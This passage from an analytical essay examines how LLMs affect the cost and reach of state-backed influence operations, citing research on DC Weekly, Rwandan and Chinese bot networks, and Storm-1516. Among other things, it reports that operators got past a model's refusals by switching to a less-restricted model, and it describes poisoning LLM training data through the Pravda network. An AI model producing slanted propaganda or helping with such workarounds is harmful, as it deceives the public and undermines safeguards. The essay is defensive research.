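Wack and colleagues also measured whether the site covered more topics. They used a statistical method that sorts words into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. From these shares they calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average was 0.29 before the switch and 0.45 after it. With natural logarithms, an article that is 91% about one topic and 9% another scores about 0.30, while a split of 83% and 17% scores about 0.46. The paper calls the increase "almost twice", but it is 55%. The average rose with every number of topics tried, from 4 to 48.

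This measure averages how mixed the topics are within each article, so it is an imperfect guide to the range of the whole site. A site with a thousand articles, each on a different single topic, would score 0. Part of the increase could come from an LLM adding general context to articles that used to stick to one subject.

A second test avoids this problem by having another language model score, from 0 to 1, how strongly each article supports a statement such as "The text mentions guns".

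| Statement | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October could account for some of this shift, but coverage of guns and crime still rose after Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The new sources may be enough to explain the rest. Wack and colleagues say the shift may have been deliberate, to make the site look like a real newspaper, or an accidental result of adopting AI. The fall in domestic news is hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan, because DC Weekly was posing as an American site.

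### Whether the rewritten articles worked

Producing more articles would help the operators less if readers found them less convincing. To test whether they did, Wack and colleagues picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period and showed them to Americans recruited online. Each person read articles from only one period. After dropping eight people who finished in under ninety seconds and four who failed an attention check, the researchers had 880 participants.

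Articles from both periods substantially increased readers' agreement with their main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = .513).

The operators therefore seem to have gained volume without losing much quality. But the survey compared material from RT and The Gateway Pundit with an LLM's versions of articles from other outlets, rather than comparing each article with its own paraphrase. With only ten articles on each side, an unusually good or bad sample could hide a real difference. Participants were also asked to read the articles, whereas a real website has to attract readers.

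Warren now puts less weight on persuasion. In 2024 he told CXOTalk that influence operations are best understood as promoting or demoting parts of a conversation. His latest known statement is an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, which Tech Policy Press published on 6 December 2026. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce it by saying that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. If that is the aim, DC Weekly's extra volume matters more than its results in a persuasion survey.

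### Choosing, translating and slanting

At DC Weekly, the LLM did several jobs that a newspaper would divide among its staff. The evidence comes from prompt leaks, which are published texts that accidentally include the operator's instructions to the LLM or the LLM's remarks about them.

Some of the leaks show that the LLM helped choose the articles. It gave a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax agency a score of 75, with the explanation that the report could affect "public trust in government agencies". An article about a threat to police officers also got 75, because it covered a significant event even though it "may not have global implications". Wack and colleagues presume that the operators used these scores to decide what to publish, either automatically or as advice to a person. But leaks appear only in published articles, so nobody outside the operation knows what scores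 the rejected articles got, or whether there was a cutoff.

The LLM then translated the Russian articles, reworded the English ones and added the slant. According to one leaked note, the article took "a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians", and according to another, it favored Republicans and Trump.

AI may save a staffed troll farm the most money on translation. The IRA paid extra for foreign-language skills, and few of its former staff claimed advanced English. LLMs make that skill much less scarce. Two Six Technologies studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found operators using AI to translate material for new audiences and to add pictures.

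Other operators have used LLMs for office work. In June 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that had produced comments and cartoons about US technology policy. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the users also used ChatGPT to edit their work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media. The Record reported in *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa* that accounts linked to the pro-Kremlin outlet Rybar used ChatGPT to draft proposals for covert operations there. These operators still answered to managers. ADF Magazine reported that in another Russian operation aimed at Africa, the ChatGPT user sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian and attributed them to a manager.

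### The Rwandan network

DC Weekly was a single website, but a network supporting Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, used an LLM to write posts for hundreds of accounts, which is closer to the IRA's business. Warren and two colleagues at the Hub reported on the network in *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, June 2024). The political scientist Morgan Wack also described their findings in an article on allAfrica (2024).

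In May 2024 a group of news organizations published "Rwanda Classified", an investigation that covered the suspicious death of a Rwandan journalist, among other subjects. The Hub found at least 464 accounts flooding the discussion, which means posting so much that readers have trouble finding anything else. Some posts attacked the reporters, and others were about unrelated topics such as sports clubs. Several of the accounts then campaigned for Kagame's re-election that July.

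Many of the accounts had been active since January, and the network had produced over 650,000 messages, or about 1,400 per account in roughly half a year. The IRA's English-language accounts averaged 1,430 each, but over two and a half years. The comparison is rough, because both totals may include reposts and nobody has published how many people worked on the Rwandan network.

Wack wrote that researchers had found most earlier networks by looking for identical text, but these accounts rarely copied word for word. Their operators had ChatGPT write many similar posts, the advantage Warren compared to chaff. OpenAI, which closed the operators' ChatGPT accounts after a lead from Clemson, still sometimes saw many accounts post the same tweet. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) also notes that there are only so many ways to word a short message, so the posts in a large enough batch start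 to look alike.

None of the posts OpenAI found had more than nine replies, likes or shares. Such low engagement matters less for flooding than it would for persuasion. The network's hashtags sometimes reached the top ten on X in Rwanda, but other accounts used them too.

The campaign continued after OpenAI closed the operators' ChatGPT accounts. They opened new ones, which OpenAI also banned. Forbidden Stories, the journalists' network behind "Rwanda Classified", later found that one of the accounts the Hub had identified was still posting, now with images made by Grok, X's own AI system.

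### Who keeps up the personas

Musser's model leaves out the work of making personas believable and winning them followers. LLMs now do some of that work.

In the network of 686 accounts that Linvill and Warren studied, the operators used an LLM to write small talk. Many of the replies were about baseball, hockey and other sports, probably to make the accounts look like ordinary people's. The operators still did some of the design themselves, since many accounts had banner images that seemed carefully chosen to go with their profile pictures. But the accounts had an average of only 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, and they did not respond when somebody answered one of their replies. The operators had automated the posts, but unlike the IRA's trolls, these accounts never moved beyond replying to strangers and so did not build an audience.

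Other operators have taken over existing accounts. In August 2024, the Australian security company CyberCX (2024) described a network of at least 5,000 X accounts controlled by an LLM-based system, which it named Green Cicada and thought was still experimental. Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) reported in *A New Brood* that AI-assisted accounts of this kind were posing as Australians, Americans and Filipinos, and that the network very likely came from China. Ella Murray, an analyst at the Hub, called it "an AI-powered troll farm" in an article by the Australian outlet Crikey, reposted by the forum user Deceptichum. According to the article, the operators had stolen all 27 of the Australian accounts from real people. Some of these had between 3,000 and 68,000 followers, and the LLM kept them active with posts about community events and local politics, but they got little engagement.

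The Rwandan operators borrowed real people's accounts rather than stealing them. Linvill told CXOTalk that the network added AI-written posts to those accounts, while their owners went on posting about other things at weekends. In both cases, a real person supplied the account's history and followers, which are the parts of a persona that are hard to produce.

An operator can also invent an expert, who needs credentials more than followers. The Russian operation in which the ChatGPT user had a manager wrote long commentaries under the name Manuel Godsin. According to Vanguard, fake think tanks promoted them, and the news portal MSN republished some. One user with an LLM could write everything published under Godsin's name, but the operation still needed the think tanks and a network of Facebook pages to make him look important.

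Even a very large network may make little use of AI-written content. OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026) describes about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which used AI-generated content.

Some states still build personas manually. In March 2026 the Hub identified about 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky that it linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Their personas included Latina women in Texas and California. Linvill told PolitiFact that such campaigns create accounts "by hand" and work them into particular communities. Euronews (2026) reported that the accounts had spent months gaining followers, then switched to pro-Iranian propaganda when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February. The IRA had used its Right and Left Trolls in much the same way ten years earlier.

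## What cheaper AI content leaves unchanged

An influence operation needs people to see its text, and it helps if the text comes from a source they trust. LLMs have made writing much cheaper, but they have done less to lower the cost of getting an audience or a trusted source. An operator who can suddenly write ten times as much will run short of readers and trusted sources instead of text, which then limits what the operation can achieve.

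Warren and Linvill have not described the Hub's findings in these economic terms, though some of Warren's remarks suggest a similar view. In 2018 he told the Technology Policy Institute that he and Linvill always joked that "it's not really about the words". He meant that the IRA's retweets mattered because of the people they pulled into the middle of the conversation. He said this four years before ChatGPT, so he was not judging LLMs.

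In 2024 Warren told CXOTalk that there was "too much attention on accounts in general". He and Linvill now start from what they call the object of influence, which is the account, website, hashtag or story that an operator wants to make more or less prominent. Whether the operator uses many fake accounts, a few good ones or none is then "a tactical question".

### Adding the cost of an audience

In the earlier worked example, an LLM cut the cost of writing a post from $0.40 to $0.18. Suppose that placing the post before readers costs another $0.60, a figure made up for illustration. The total then falls from $1.00 to $0.78, a saving of 22%, compared with 55% on the writing alone. Even if the writing were free, the total would fall by only 40%. Placement now makes up 77% of the cost, so the operator has more to gain from cutting placement costs than from cutting writing costs further.

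The example assumes the $0.60 stays fixed. It could rise if many operators post more and compete for the same readers. It could also fall if cheap text helps build an audience, as the operators of DC Weekly presumably hoped when they filled their site with ordinary news.

The 686 AI-run accounts in Linvill and Warren's *Digital Yard Signs* reduced the work of placement by posting only replies, but they got few likes and reposts. Linvill and Warren compare the posts to yard signs, which can make a candidate look popular even if nobody stops to read them. The network was probably domestic, so it is evidence of what cheap production yields, not of how states behave. Its low engagement fits the economic argument, but there was no similar network with human writers for comparison. Dull text may have limited engagement as much as the accounts' lack of followers did.

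### The Cartier story

States have found other ways to reach readers. One is narrative laundering, which DC Weekly's operators used to hide where their invented stories came from. In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) followed one such story through the stages of placement, layering and integration.

Placement happened on 30 September 2023, when a YouTube account posted its first and only video. In it, a woman said she had been an intern at Cartier in New York. She held up a receipt and claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million there and then got her fired.

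Layering moves a story toward more credible sources. On 2 October a news site in Burkina Faso reported the claim, and at least four other African sites followed within hours, with the video as their only evidence. The Nation, a Nigerian site, listed its article among sponsored content, but readers who arrived from social media would not have seen the listing. Linvill told CXOTalk that somebody, probably in Russia, had paid for the West African coverage.

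DC Weekly published its version on 3 October. The same day, an X account called Woke Martin, whose 306 followers were all empty accounts, mentioned The Nation's article in almost a dozen replies to right-leaning influencers. One of those influencers, Lord Bebo, posted a thread the next day that got nearly 750,000 views. More than three dozen Russian outlets also ran the story and cited The Nation.

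By then it had reached the integration stage, with real users spreading it. They shared it in English on X well over 20,000 times. On 7 October the Italian news site Open published proof that the woman was a student and salon manager living in St. Petersburg.

An LLM could have done little of this work. The video needed an actress, the African article needed a payment, and the influencers already had followers. Linvill and Warren write that producing the lie was "not nearly so difficult as making it go viral".

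However, they also say that the most dramatic change since Soviet times is that operators can build a credible-looking news outlet from scratch, partly with AI. If so, AI has also made it cheaper to look trustworthy. In the Cartier case, though, the fake outlet seems to have mattered less than the real one, The Nation. Russian media credited The Nation, as did a post with more than a million views.

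Warren compares the method to a Cold War campaign in which the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, blamed the AIDS virus on an American laboratory. It began in 1983 with a fake letter to an Indian newspaper that the KGB had created. Warren says such stories used to take years to catch on, whereas the Cartier story took only four days. But the AIDS story lasted, and Linvill and Warren cite a 2006 study in which as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed it. The newer stories haven't been around long enough for anyone to know whether they will last as long, and the AIDS story is famous partly because it was unusually successful.

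### Renting an audience

Linvill told CXOTalk that paying real people to post is "far cheaper" for Russia than running a troll farm. He gave no prices, but the claim makes economic sense. An operator can pay an influencer for a single post and reach followers the influencer may have spent years gathering. The operator also avoids the risk of building a persona that the platform then suspends.

Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Ukraine*, describe how unpredictable the results can be. In late October 2024 a new account posted a video of men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin dressed as a Trump supporter. The video passed through several pro-Russian channels before reaching Lord Bebo, an X account that Linvill and Warren believe belonged to a network of influencers recruited for Russia. Lord Bebo's post got nearly 100,000 views. Another pro-Russian account posted the video 26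 minutes later and got 12.4 million. Linvill and Warren do not say whether anybody paid the second account. Either way, an operator who pays an account to post a video can't be sure it will spread, and most of the views may come from a different account.

Both stories came from a Russian campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516. The French government unit Viginum studied 77 of the campaign's stories. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) reports that Viginum found paid influencers did most of the amplification and saw no widespread use of bot networks. However, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, lists bot accounts among the campaign's usual tools. Both findings can be true if the campaign used bots but they contributed little to the amplification.

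### How much attention the stories got

Warren, Linvill and Saucier measured what Storm-1516 got for its efforts. They took 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by the Zelenskyys, released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each story had a distinctive keyword, such as "Bugatti", that hardly anybody had used about Zelenskyy before. For each week they calculated the share of X posts about the couple that contained the keyword, and did the same for Google searches. They then estimated

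yᵢₜ = aᵢ + B₀Week0ᵢₜ + B₁Week1ᵢₜ + … + B₄Week4ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is story i's share in week t, and aᵢ is its average share over the four weeks before release. B₀ measures how far the share rose above that baseline in the week of release, B₁ does the same for the following week, and so on. The last term, eᵢₜ, is the unexplained remainder.

| Measure | Before release | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
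| X posts with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | 7.5% | 1% |
| Google searches with the keywords | about 0 | over 5% | 2.5% |
| X posts implying that Zelenskyy was corrupt | 10% | about 17% | not given |

X had about 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so 7.5% of a week's total would be roughly 39,000 posts. Other people presumably wrote most of those 39,000, whereas the 686 AI-run accounts had to produce their 130,000 posts themselves.

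The keyword counts include posts that mocked or debunked a story. The third measure leaves out fact-checks, and its rise suggests that the stories added to talk of corruption instead of just replacing other accusations. The method can't rule out the effect of other events that week, but few would make people write "Bugatti" next to "Zelenskyy". The 11 stories were among at least 65 that Storm-1516 released in the period, and the others may have done worse.

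A campaign can draw attention without persuading people, and Warren and his coauthors note that earlier studies of foreign influence found no change in votes or attitudes. They argue that a campaign can still work if lawmakers mistake a loud conversation for their supporters' opinion, but they did not test this. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of campaigns, but likewise treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

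Storm-1516 has kept growing. Maitland and Lee (2025), in *400 and Counting*, found that in NewsGuard's database, influence operations overtook Russia's official state media in 2025 as the biggest source of false claims about the war. This finding is based on the number of claims and doesn't measure how many people saw them.

### Proofreading

Someone still has to check what an LLM writes. Warren told CXOTalk that this is a drawback of scale. He estimated that about 0.5% to 1% of DC Weekly's texts were published without proofreading and revealed the prompt, which at a hundred articles a day would be one every day or two.

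An operator can catch these errors by having someone read each draft, which costs $0.08 in wages in the worked example. Catching one leak therefore costs $8 if one draft in a hundred contains a leak, and $16 if one in two hundred does. A network of disposable accounts might reasonably accept the leaks, but for a site that depends on looking like a real newspaper, one leak can expose the whole operation. This weakness may not last, because a simple filter for telltale phrases would catch many leaks at almost no cost.

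Other mistakes are harder to filter. On the first day DC Weekly used an LLM at scale, the model turned a Fox weather report into "FOX Weather's Exploitative Coverage of Hurricane Lee". Linvill and Warren suggest such failures may have led the operators to have the LLM score articles before publication. The LLM also sometimes refused to add the slant. The operators of the 686 accounts seem to have dealt with refusals by switching from OpenAI's model to Dolphin, which has fewer restrictions.

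### Whether defenders gain as much

Warren told CXOTalk that each advantage AI gives attackers has a "mirrored advantage" for defenders. His main example was detecting reworded posts. When a troll farm paid people to put the same message in their own words, he would have struggled to spot the common source. An LLM can now reduce each post to its core message and match it with the others.

Warren and colleagues' study of posts about Zelenskyy gives a rough idea of how well a cheap model can recognize a claim. They had GPT-4o mini judge whether posts implied that he was corrupt, and two people checked 299 of its answers. When the model flagged a post, it was right 87% of the time, but it found only 58% of the posts the people flagged. Many of its errors came from posts that depended on a picture or an earlier message it didn't have. A newer model with that context should do better. But recognizing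 a claim doesn't prove that one operator is behind it, since real supporters repeat each other too.

Defenders also start late. Warren cited work by his colleague Morgan Wack, which found that fact-checks take, on average, three or four times as long to appear as false claims take to reach most of their spread (75%, as Warren recalled). If a claim gets that far in two days, the fact-check appears on day six or eight and can affect at most the last quarter of the spread. AI can shorten the delay, but somebody still has to establish the facts, as Open did by tracing the supposed intern to St. Petersburg.

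Platforms may not want to use the tools they have. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users who can't recognize fakes won't leave because of them. Warren is more optimistic, noting that Amazon spends heavily on removing fake reviews because they make shopping worse. But a misleading review can lose Amazon a customer, while an argument with a fake account may keep somebody on a social network for longer. Platforms do sometimes act. Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts.

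Warren's claim is convincing as a statement about what the technology can do. He added that defenders would have to invest in it, but the delays and weak incentives give reason to doubt that they will invest as much as attackers do.

### Operations that need no trust

The argument about scarce trust works poorly for flooding, because an operator who wants to bury a topic doesn't need anybody to believe the posts. Warren (2025) proposed, in the summary of a talk, that an operator's goals shape the techniques it chooses. Linvill told CXOTalk that flooding is what China seems to do best. It sends a thousand bots at a hashtag it dislikes, or harasses a person it wants to silence. In one case, thousands of accounts threatened a Chinese dissident in the United States and his teenage daughter.

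If placement costs nothing, the LLM saves the full 55% in the worked example. But flooding was cheap before LLMs. Linvill said new accounts cost virtually nothing and that one Chinese campaign, Spamouflage, creates thousands a day. An LLM mostly adds variety, which makes the flood harder to filter, as in Rwanda.

Some operators want the platform to notice them, so better detection would only help them. Warren described campaigns that use an obviously fake network to promote a topic they want to suppress, so that the platform's defenses against artificial promotion block it. He had seen Pinterest remove a topic entirely for this reason.

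### Agents and chatbots

A more basic objection is that AI may also make audiences cheaper to build. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and coordinate toward a goal while varying what they say. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could find suitable communities, test messages on them and win followers around the clock, which took the IRA's staff months.

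They cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of what the IRA posted on Twitter in 2016, and that the posts had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labor, which AI agents could overcome. If agents cut placement in the worked example from $0.60 to $0.20, the total would fall to $0.38, and the argument that writing is only a small part of the cost would be much weaker.

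AI agents don't give people more time to read, though. A single swarm might win a large audience cheaply, but many swarms would compete for the same people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect that users and ranking algorithms faced with a flood of AI posts may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would make established influencers more valuable to hire.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and AI supplying volume and translation. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the components already exist and a good swarm would be hard to detect.

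Chatbots may give operators a cheaper way to gain trust than paying influencers. When a chatbot repeats an operator's lie, the operator benefits from the trust people place in the chatbot. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes a Russia-linked fake video that falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The video appeared in October 2026, the day after early voting began, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims.

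Mass-produced text could help influence operations get their material into the text collected for LLMs. According to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that the programs collecting this text will pick them up. This approach depends more on volume than on human readers, and LLMs have made large volumes of text cheap to produce.
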